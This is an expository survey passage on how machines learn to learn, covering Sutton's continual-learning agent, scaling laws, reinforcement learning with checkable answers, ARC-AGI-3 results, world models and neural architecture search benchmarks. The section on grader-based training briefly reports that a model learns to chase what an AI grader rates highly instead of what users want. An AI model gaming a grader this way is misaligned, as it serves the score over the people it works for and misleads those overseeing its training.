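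Sutton thinks LLMs fail this test because their weights stay fixed while people use them. He and Javed don't consider in-context learning enough, because they want the network to keep forming new concepts. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Sutton still regards LLMs as a breakthrough in language, which he estimates is a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

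The same argument counts against Clune's generated environments. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because any program that generates it will be tiny compared with the world. His interviewers pointed out that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation. Javed answered that engineers have to correct the simulator whenever it differs from the road, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. An automatic environment generator would partly address Javed's objection by taking over some of the engineers' work, but it wouldn't address Sutton's unless what agents learn in small generated worlds carries over to the real world.

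Learning continually is hard for present networks. If a network updates all its weights after a single new example, it can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton's remedy begins by giving every weight its own learning rate, or step size, and adjusting these rates automatically. His older algorithm IDBD shows how this works for a simple predictor that multiplies each input x_i by a weight θ_i and adds up the results. After a prediction error δ, it makes the updates

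$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \mu\, \delta\, x_i\, h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{\beta_i}, \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha_i\, \delta\, x_i ,$$

where h_i is a fading record of recent changes to that weight and μ is a small constant that a person chooses. If the new error pushes the weight in the same direction as the recent changes, the step size α_i grows. If it pushes the other way, the recent changes probably went too far, and the step size shrinks. Weights that already work well can thus become hard to disturb, while others stay quick to change.

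The second part of the remedy is to keep adding units with fresh random weights to the network, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety in its initial random weights. The continual backprop algorithm does this, and training then determines which of the new units are useful. Javed doubts that these methods would work on an existing LLM. He would train a new model with them from the beginning, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

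Both parts belong to OaK, Sutton's design for a complete agent. According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every component of OaK learns continually, every weight has a step size of its own, and the agent keeps creating abstractions in five steps. A squirrel that wants to reach a bird feeder can illustrate them:

1. The agent constructs a feature, such as a signal that is on whenever it is sitting on the feeder.
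2. It sets itself the subtask of turning that signal on.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the agent will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with the model, comparing a trip to the feeder with other options without thinking through each muscle movement.

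Sutton says he has "a vision and inklings" of how to carry all this out. He considers continual deep learning the most important early step because it would make the others possible. He also says that nobody in the field has yet learned a model and then planned with it. That claim is too strong, since DeepMind's MuZero did so for board games and Atari games in 2019. Javed's narrower claim that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself is easier to defend.

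OaK also combines reinforcement learning with meta-learning and architecture search. Tuning the step sizes is a form of meta-learning, and adding and testing units is a modest search over the network's structure. Sutton leaves out the separate outer loop that trains many agents on many tasks. He wants one agent to make all these improvements during its own life, which avoids the need to train the other agents but leaves only one stream of experience from which to learn how to learn.

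### Two companies betting on experience

Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say it aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge, from basic movement to major intellectual discoveries, through its own experience and without pre-training. This position is stricter than that of Sutton, who does not object in principle to starting from prior knowledge, or Javed, who accepts any amount of pre-training so long as learning continues afterwards.

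An agent without pre-training starts out behaving more or less at random, so its progress depends heavily on how efficiently it learns. That may be one reason Ineffable hired Junhyuk Oh to run its RL work. Oh led the 2020 paper on discovering update rules and later worked with Silver on DiscoRL, a learned update rule. Kahn infers from the appointment that Ineffable will try to automate RL research. If so, the best-funded attempt to build intelligence from experience will also rely on meta-learning. In September 2026 the company was ten months old and had no product, according to The Next Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports*. It does not appear to have published any technical results.

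Sutton and Javed founded a much smaller company, Oak Lab, in July 2026. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, because storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton answers that efficiency will improve a hundredfold in ten years if it doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, an agent that could run on 2,000 watts today would be enough, but nobody has built one.

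The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes Oak Lab's first technical result. Sutton and Javed extended IDBD to neural networks and compared the new version, NetworkIDBD, with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights. They tested both on data that mixed a real pattern with noise. The standard method fit much of the noise, while NetworkIDBD learned the pattern. This supports using separate step sizes, but the tests measured prediction. They don't show whether an agent that learns this way would develop the abilities that *Reward is enough* describes.

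## Two rival views: scale one architecture, or build in structure

Clune and Sutton disagree about how to improve the way machines learn, but both think it needs deliberate work. Most LLM developers instead train one architecture on a very large amount of text, continue with RL, and rely on the ability to learn new tasks emerging along the way. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and François Chollet doubt that training on data is enough. They argue, in different ways, that a good learner needs the right structure before it starts learning.

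### Why scaling might make the other searches unnecessary

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many shapes and sizes to predict text. The prediction error L fell smoothly as the number of weights N grew,

$$L(N) \propto N^{-0.076},$$

so a network with ten times as many weights had about 16% less error, provided it had enough data. Making the network deeper and narrower, or shallower and wider, barely changed the error as long as N stayed the same. An engineer with a workable transformer would then gain more by enlarging it than by searching for a better arrangement of its layers. But these experiments mostly compared transformers with other transformers, so they cannot rule out a better family of designs.

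Scaling may also do the work of meta-learning. The internet contains many kinds of document, each with its own pattern, such as a glossary, the record of a chess game or a list of exam answers. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out from the earlier words which pattern it is dealing with. If T stands for the hidden pattern, the best possible prediction is

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_{T} p(T \mid x_{1:t})\; p(x_{t+1} \mid T, x_{1:t}).$$

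Suppose a document lists pairs of words, and two rules for forming the pairs seem equally likely at first. If each pair is four times as probable under the first rule as under the second, then after three pairs the first rule is 64 times as likely as the second. A good predictor can then complete the fourth pair with some confidence. Training pushes an LLM towards the same predictions, although the LLM does not calculate these odds explicitly. Every badly predicted word adds to the error, so a network that infers the rule from two examples has a lower error than one that needs twenty.

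This is in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, describes it as meta-learning with two loops. Training on text is the outer loop, and reading the examples in a prompt is the inner loop. The task distribution p(T) is whatever people happened to write, and nobody designed the tasks or a procedure for learning them.

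Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly reproduce behaviours that researchers used to obtain through special training schemes. They add that without precise measures it is hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning. A model may only be recognising a pattern that appeared many times in its training data, which would look the same as meta-learning if the new task resembled those in training.

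In-context learning, the unplanned form of meta-learning, depended on both the training data and an architecture that people had already found. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. Transformers learned in context when the same characters came in bursts and when many characters were rare, two patterns also found in the words of ordinary text. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, did not acquire the ability from the same data.

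### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Predicting text teaches a model what people wrote, including their mistakes. Developers therefore continue with RL on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes K attempted solutions y_1, …, y_K to a problem x. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code that the model wrote, and gives a reward r_i of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common version of the update is

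$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where r̄ is the average reward of the K attempts. This is the policy-gradient step again, except that each attempt now competes with the others. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, and the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the successful ones.

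If all 16 attempts fail, the model doesn't change. Pretraining helps avoid this, because a model trained on a lot of mathematics solves some problems by luck or imitation, and RL can build on those successes. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this kind of RL directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to reconsider its steps and try other approaches without being told to. Some researchers now use meta-RL to train LLMs explicitly to adapt over several attempts, but the standard method only scores each solution.

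*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says that to succeed, this kind of training needs a pretrained model that knows enough about the subject and an exact test of correctness. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, and the results there have been very good. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

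Most work has no such test. Developers can use another AI model as the grader, but the model being trained may then learn what gets a high grade. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly but very poor at working out what the user wanted.

### The results on ARC-AGI-3

Success on checkable problems might only mean that developers have covered more subjects. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test instead whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task by acting in it. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of ten people from the general public could finish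 it.

The score rewards learning with few actions. If a person needed h actions to complete a level and the AI needed *m*, the AI earns

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{m}\right)^2,$$

with a limit on the credit for beating the human. Thinking costs nothing, but an AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets only 1% for the level. Later levels count for more than early ones.

The four frontier models tested in *ARC-AGI-3* scored between 0.10% and 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. By July, the best verified score on the private games had risen to 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its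 successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% on the same setups. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 81.2%.

On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. Chollet had guessed that a frontier model would take about a year to master the test, depending on how much developers targeted it, but one did so in about six months.

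Astra's result would be less impressive if the company had trained the model on thousands of similar games, because the test would then fall inside p(T). ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with earlier versions of ARC-AGI, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC Prize reports no such sign for Astra, and the private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so Astra's result is good evidence that a model can learn new games efficiently. It is weaker evidence about tasks without fixed rules or a definite end, and ARC Prize does not regard the score as proof of general intelligence.

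### Fixed weights and a changing architecture

Sutton and Javed object that an LLM cannot really learn from experience because its weights stay fixed while people use it. Its defenders have a good reply in the game results, which show that part of this apparent inability to learn was a loss of memory. Astra's weights were fixed on both setups, but its score rose from 62.7% on the standard setup to 99.9% on the adapted one, where it could keep more of its earlier reasoning. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the history when it gets too long. These two features had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in July. In one game, it finished all six levels on OpenAI's setup, while no frontier model had got past the first level on the official one.

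The reply works best for tasks that fit into that memory. People can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in about 20 minutes, but learning a profession takes years, and a compressed record of those years would leave out a great deal. Developers can later update the model's weights by training it on records of its work. But they then decide when the model learns and from what, whereas Sutton's agent learns all the time.

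People also built the memory system. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% score to the harness, the software that people build around a model to control its tools and memory. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the weights. However, the team replayed the games that went badly with a stronger setting of the model and kept the better score.

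The apparent advantage of added structure may not last. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas in harnesses will end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. Astra partly supports this prediction. With only its own notes to rely on, it invented a compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in each game. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It does support the view that such models are useful, but here the network made them itself, as a supporter of scaling would have hoped.

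However, the architecture isn't entirely fixed. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same block of layers several times. Studies have found that such a network can match an ordinary transformer with 50 to 90% less computation. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the use of loops to keep the model's reasoning readable, while the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka treats the details as rumours. If the savings are real, a better architecture is very valuable even to a company that believes in scaling. It is still unclear whether an automated search would find one sooner than people do.

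### Zador's genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), Zador argued that most animal behaviour is innate rather than learned. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without being taught. Their genes produce brains already wired for these activities, and the wiring also makes later learning fast. On this view, machine-learning researchers have tried to use data to reproduce what animals get mostly from their genes.

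The genes cannot hold a complete wiring diagram, though. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with perhaps 1,000 connections each. Naming one target among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}.$$

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits, which is about 600,000 times too few to specify every connection in the brain. It must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck and thought it might help, because short rules cannot store details and are more likely to capture what many situations have in common.

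A supporter of scaling can use the same numbers to argue for the opposite view. A genome that small can't hold most of what an adult knows, so that knowledge has to come from experience. The comparison with LLMs also depends on what pretraining corresponds to. If it corresponds to an animal's lifetime, LLMs need far more data than animals do. But Zador himself noted that training an artificial network resembles evolution as well as learning, so pretraining could instead correspond to evolution, and in-context learning to what an animal learns in its lifetime.

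Zador's case for inborn structure is also a case for architecture search, because evolution produced that structure by varying it and keeping the variants that worked. This process is an outer loop around the learning of individual animals, so in this respect Zador is closer to Clune than to an engineer who builds modules by hand. His argument also suggests what to search for. Most architecture searches choose a network's layers and connections directly, but a search that imitated the genome would look for short rules that generate them, perhaps along with some of the initial weights.

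### LeCun's world model

LeCun would have people draw the outline. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent with six modules, which handle perception, short-term memory, prediction, costs, action and the coordination of the rest. The central one is the world model, written W here, which predicts the state that will follow an action. To decide what to do, the agent imagines a series of actions u_1, …, u_H and looks for the one with the lowest total cost:

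$$\min_{u_1, \dots, u_H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} C(s_{t+1}), \qquad s_{t+1} = W(s_t, u_t).$$

LeCun points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and he attributes this to a model of the physical world that the teenager already has. An agent with such a model could foresee a crash and avoid it without having experienced one, so it would need far less RL.

The world model should not predict everything. When a car drives past a tree, the exact movement of each leaf is unpredictable and does not matter. LeCun therefore wants one network to turn what the agent sees into a shorter description, and another to predict only the next description. The first network could end up describing every scene in the same way, which would make the predictions always correct but useless, so training has to include something that prevents this.

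Assran and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Meta in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen. This supports LeCun's method of prediction more than his six-module design, because the experiment left out most of the modules. The model's networks were transformers, and they too learned from a huge amount of data.

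LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, that pursues world models. He continues to regard LLMs as a dead end on the way to human-level AI. One of his arguments, from talks he gave in 2023, is that a model which writes one word at a time will drift away from correct answers. If each word has a chance ε of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n words is correct with probability

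$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n .$$

With ε = 0.01 and n = 500, that is below 1%. The formula assumes that mistakes can never be corrected, but models trained with RL do detect and correct their mistakes. If errors compounded this way, the long mathematical proofs of 2026 would have been practically impossible.

His argument about the physical world is harder to dismiss, because text leaves out much of what an agent needs to know to act in it. But LLMs are improving there too. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics test on which the previous best was 20%.

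LeCun also wants people to fix the agent's basic cost functions, so that it can learn how to reach its goals but not change them. He and Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that the wish to dominate others is a product of evolution, and that machines need not have it because they do not evolve. Even if they are right, their argument is less reassuring about a system like Clune's, in which agents may evolve.

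### Chollet on priors and efficiency

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) changed the question from how well a system performs to how efficiently it acquires skill. He gave a formal definition, which in simplified form averages the following ratio over a range of tasks:

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} .$$

The difficulty increases the more a task differs from anything the system has met before. Priors are the knowledge the system has from the start. A designer can increase skill through priors, by programming in the solution, or through experience, by providing unlimited practice. Both increase the denominator. Chollet doesn't claim that more built-in knowledge makes a system more intelligent. He wants machines and people to be tested with the same priors, which he takes from research on infants. *ARC-AGI-3* assumes an understanding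 of objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the fact that some things pursue goals.

Astra's performance is less conclusive by this definition than on the test's own scale. The test counts actions inside each game but not earlier training. A full accounting would include both that training and the years human players spent handling objects and playing other games, but nobody has a convincing way to compare the two.

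In the abstract of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), Chollet wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* describes the alternative he is pursuing at his company, Ndea. The system would assemble a program for each new problem from reusable parts and add any useful new parts it discovered to a library. Like Zador's argument, this leads back to search, but for programs rather than network architectures.

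The 2026 results support Chollet's point that adapting to a new problem matters more than recalling old ones, but they count against his expectation that LLM-based systems would struggle to adapt. The next version of his test, ARC-AGI-4, will focus on creating new ideas, which Faisal says the organisers call the "invention gap".

### Where the four views disagree

In the table, "implied" marks a prediction that follows from a view but that its proponents have not made explicitly, and "not stated" marks a question they do not answer in their main papers.

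| Question | Search for everything (Clune) | Reward and experience (Silver, Sutton) | Scale one architecture | Build in structure (Zador, LeCun, Chollet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does architecture search pay? | Yes. Learned architectures will replace hand-made ones. | It is secondary. Sutton's agent adds and tests units as it learns. | Little. Size and data matter more than shape. | Zador: yes (implied). LeCun: people should design the modules. Chollet: not stated. |
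| Do learned learners generalise? | Yes, given varied enough environments. | Sutton: only if the weights go on changing. Silver: not stated. | Yes. In-context learning broadens with scale. | Zador: best on tasks like those that shaped the structure (implied). LeCun: with a good world model. Chollet: if they can recombine what they know. |
| Where do tasks come from? | An algorithm generates them. | From one long life in a rich world. | From human text, then from problems with checkable answers. | LeCun: from video and action in the physical world. Zador and Chollet: not stated for training. |
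| Does combining the methods add anything? | Yes. The three pillars need each other. | Sutton: yes, inside a single agent. Silver: not stated. | No. The computation is better spent on a larger model (implied). | Zador: yes, as evolution and learning do (implied). LeCun and Chollet: not stated. |
| Can the resulting goals be known? | Not stated, though Clune considers this path the more dangerous one. | Silver and Sutton: people can correct the reward as they see its effects. | Partly, while the model's written reasoning stays readable. | LeCun: yes, if people fix the basic costs. Zador: machines need not want to dominate. Chollet: not stated. |

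## Does automated architecture search beat human design?

Clune expected searched architectures to replace hand-made ones, but the scaling experiments of Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a transformer's shape hardly matters. Researchers have compared searched and hand-made designs directly since 2016, at first mostly on two small benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 tiny colour photographs for a network to sort into ten classes. Penn Treebank is a body of English text in which a network predicts each next word. It is scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better.

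### A controller that learns to design networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network to design others. The designer, which they called the controller, is a small recurrent network that writes out an architecture as a sequence of choices. For CIFAR-10 the search repeats four steps:

1. For each layer, the controller picks the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers that feed into it. Each choice influences the next.
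2. A program builds the network and trains it from scratch, with 50 passes through 45,000 photographs.
3. The program measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other photographs and cubes it to get the reward, which widens the gaps between good networks.
4. A policy-gradient step adjusts the controller's own weights, with each reward measured against a running average of earlier results.

Step 2 takes a huge amount of computation. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks for CIFAR-10, using 800 GPUs (the chips on which networks usually train) at once. White and colleagues report that the search took two weeks, while *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives 28 days, which works out to either 11,200 or 22,400 GPU-days.

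The best network the search found misclassified 4.47% of the test photographs. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65%. DenseNet, a human design, had an error of 3.74% in a comparable version and 3.46% in its best. On Penn Treebank, the controller designed a new recurrent cell, the unit that such a network applies at every word. The cell achieved a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. The search therefore matched human designers on images and, for the moment, beat them on text.

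### Regularised evolution

A follow-up to this work narrowed the search to the design of cells, and still needed 2,000 GPU-days. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched the same space without a controller:

1. Train 100 networks with random cells.
2. Draw 25 of them at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent's architecture with one random change, which either replaces an operation or gives it a different input.
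4. Train the copy, add it to the population and remove the oldest network.

Earlier evolutionary searches usually removed the worst network instead of the oldest. But training involves luck, so a mediocre design can get one good score and keep producing offspring for the rest of the search. If the search always removes the oldest network, a design can survive only through copies that also score well when trained from scratch.

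The full search trained 20,000 networks in about a week on 450 GPUs, or 3,150 GPU-days. Real and colleagues also ran evolution, RL and random search five times each with the same code. Evolution found good networks sooner than RL, but by the end the two were about equally accurate, and both had beaten random search. The evolved networks needed less computation to run than RL's. The team then enlarged one evolved network by hand and set a new record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

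### Sharing weights and making the choice continuous

Both methods train thousands of networks and discard nearly all the weights. Weight sharing avoids this waste. The search trains one large network that contains every candidate operation at every connection, so each candidate architecture is a part of it. To test a candidate, the program switches off the rest of the network and measures the candidate's accuracy with the existing weights. ENAS introduced this method in 2018 with an RL controller. Weight sharing reduced the computation from thousands of GPU-days to about one, according to *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019).

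Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, went further and did away with separate candidates during the search. In DARTS every connection runs all its possible operations at once and mixes their outputs. If x is the data at node i of a cell, the connection from i to j computes

$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp\big(a_o^{(i,j)}\big)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp\big(a_{o'}^{(i,j)}\big)}\; o(x),$$

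where 𝒪 is the set of operations and each operation o has an adjustable score a_o. Suppose a connection offers a small filter, a large filter and simple averaging, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The output is then 67% small filter, 24% large filter and 9% averaging. A slight change in a score changes the mixture slightly, so the search can follow a slope where the earlier methods had to try one design after another.

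The scores and the weights solve two nested problems on separate data:

$$\min_{a}\ \mathcal{L}_{val}\big(\theta^*(a), a\big), \qquad \theta^*(a) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{train}(\theta, a).$$

Here 𝓛_train is the error on the training photographs and 𝓛_val the error on photographs held back from training. Finding the best weights θ* after every change to the scores would take far too long. DARTS instead looks ahead by a single training step and moves the scores down the slope

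$$\nabla_a\, \mathcal{L}_{val}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}(\theta, a),\ a\big),$$

which is a meta-gradient through one step of learning. It then takes an ordinary training step on the weights, and alternates between the two. At the end it keeps the two strongest incoming connections at each node, with the strongest operation on each. A larger network built from the resulting cells trains from scratch.

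The held-back photographs are essential. When Liu and colleagues used all the data to fit both the scores and the weights, alternating between the two, the resulting network's error was 4.16%, worse than the 3.29% they got from random search.

| Search method | Architectures judged | GPU-days of search | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL controller | 12,800, each trained | 11,200 or 22,400 | 3.65% |
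| Regularised evolution | 20,000, each trained | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Many, with shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | A continuous mixture, four runs | 4 | 2.76% |
| Random search by Liu and colleagues | 24, each trained briefly | 4 | 3.29% |

Liu and colleagues attributed the low compute use of DARTS to gradient descent. *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* calls this a misunderstanding and attributes the saving to weight sharing. The figures for ENAS support the second explanation, because ENAS used RL and needed just as little compute. The last column is less informative than it looks, because the networks also differed in their search spaces and training recipes.

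### Random search on equal terms

The random search in the table had a budget similar to DARTS's but examined only 24 designs. The comparison in the ENAS paper used a single random design. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, made random search more efficient by starting many random architectures and stopping the weak ones early. In nine GPU-days on CIFAR-10, this method tried more than 700 architectures, and the best had an average error of 3.03%. DARTS, which they reran with ten GPU-days, reached 2.78%. Better use of the budget closed about half the gap between the earlier random baseline and DARTS. On Penn Treebank it closed most of the gap, with a perplexity of 56.4 against 55.9 for DARTS.

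Li and Talwalkar then combined random search with weight sharing. After they tuned it, the method reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10. On Penn Treebank it reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than DARTS, but this rose to 56.5 when they repeated the search with different random seeds. Chance variation between runs can therefore be larger than the difference between two search methods. They also checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018, and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

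Yu and colleagues used an even simpler control: they picked one architecture at random and trained it exactly like the winner of a search. They ran each method ten times. On CIFAR-10, random picks averaged 96.48% accuracy, DARTS 96.62%, ENAS 96.76% and a method called NAO 96.86%. On Penn Treebank, random picks did better on average than DARTS and NAO. The team concluded that none of the methods significantly outperformed random choice, which is a little too strong because their own statistical tests distinguish ENAS and NAO from random choice on CIFAR-10. Even there, though, the gain was very small, at less than half a percentage point.

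Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to weight sharing. They ranked architectures by their accuracy with shared weights and again by their accuracy after separate training, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For recurrent cells τ was −0.004, so accuracy with shared weights gave no information about which cell was better. For image networks it was 0.195, so shared weights put two architectures in the right order only about 60% of the time. When the team trained the candidates separately, the image searches beat random choice by a significant margin. The search strategies could work, but sharing weights to reduce computation had made the scores they relied on inaccurate.

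### The training recipe and the search space

If random architectures do nearly as well as searched ones, the high accuracies must come from somewhere else. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets to find out where. For each method and dataset they trained eight searched and eight random architectures from the same space with the same recipe. Their measure was the relative improvement

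$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_{search} - Acc_{random}}{Acc_{random}} .$$

The results ranged from −3.44 to +2.87. The searched networks were worse on average than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations, and only one method, PDARTS, did better on all five datasets.

The training recipe mattered much more than the search. Yang and colleagues took random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them with different sets of common techniques, such as blanking out part of each image, altering the images automatically and training for longer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by over 3 percentage points between the simplest and most elaborate recipes, whereas the largest gain from any search was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

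The search space itself explained most of the rest. The team fully trained 214 random architectures from it, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Replacing the available operations with a deliberately worse set lowered the average by only 0.18 points. People had designed the overall wiring so well that almost any operations placed inside it worked. The ranking within that narrow range was also unstable. When the team trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, the two rankings had a τ of just 0.48.

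These results undermine the early claims for search in cell-based spaces, but don't show that search is useless everywhere. A method cannot gain much where all the designs are good. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) looked at NASBench-101, the space of 423,624 architectures mentioned earlier, for which the true accuracies are known. Even after training 2,000 networks, random search found one that scored 93.66% on average, compared with 94.18% for the best possible choice, so a better method could still improve on it, but only by about half a percentage point.

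### What would count as a fair test

A fair test has to distinguish random sampling, which returns one random design, from random search, which tries many and keeps the best. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing a new method against both, and giving random search as much time as the new method. For example, Yang and colleagues' 214 architectures had an average accuracy of 97.03%, and the best reached 97.56%. A new method that found a network with 97.3% accuracy would beat random sampling but lose to a long random search.

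A fair comparison also requires both sides to use the same search space and final training recipe, with several runs using different random seeds. The budget should include the computation researchers spent tuning the search method itself. Yang and colleagues found that no search paper reported this. The comparison should cover several datasets, because methods tuned on CIFAR-10 often did worse on the others. If speed matters, the competing networks should be equally fast. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) ensured this by accepting only random networks whose running time was within a millisecond of the target. It also compared its search with well-known designs from the same space.

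These comparisons are all between search methods. A fair comparison with human design requires tuning the human design equally, and results on Penn Treebank show how much tuning can matter. The cell that Zoph and Le's controller designed had beaten every earlier model with a perplexity of 62.4. Within two years, better training had brought the LSTM, a recurrent cell that people designed in 1997, to 57.3. Li and Talwalkar also list a result in which 13 GPU-days of automated tuning, without changing the cell, brought the LSTM to 56.3, within a point of the best searched cells. A hand-made change to the network's output layer then lowered this to 54.4, better than any of the searched cells, although they would probably have gained from the same change.

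### Searching for a better transformer

Transformers were a harder test because people had already spent years improving them. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched a space of small computer programs, each defining the block that a language model repeats from layer to layer. The programs consisted of elementary operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention, which a transformer uses to draw information from other positions, was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them.

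Because of this freedom, 78% of random programs as long as a transformer's broke down numerically within five minutes of training. To avoid this, So and colleagues started the evolution from copies of the transformer. Each candidate had a fixed training budget, and its score was its perplexity at the end, so a change that slowed down each step could still improve the score if the network then needed far fewer steps. The search stopped weak candidates early, which reduced the average time per candidate to 1.1 hours on a TPU, Google's own training chip. It tried about 25,000 programs.

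Two simple changes produced most of the gain. A transformer's feed-forward layers contain a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The search squared its output:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x)^2 .$$

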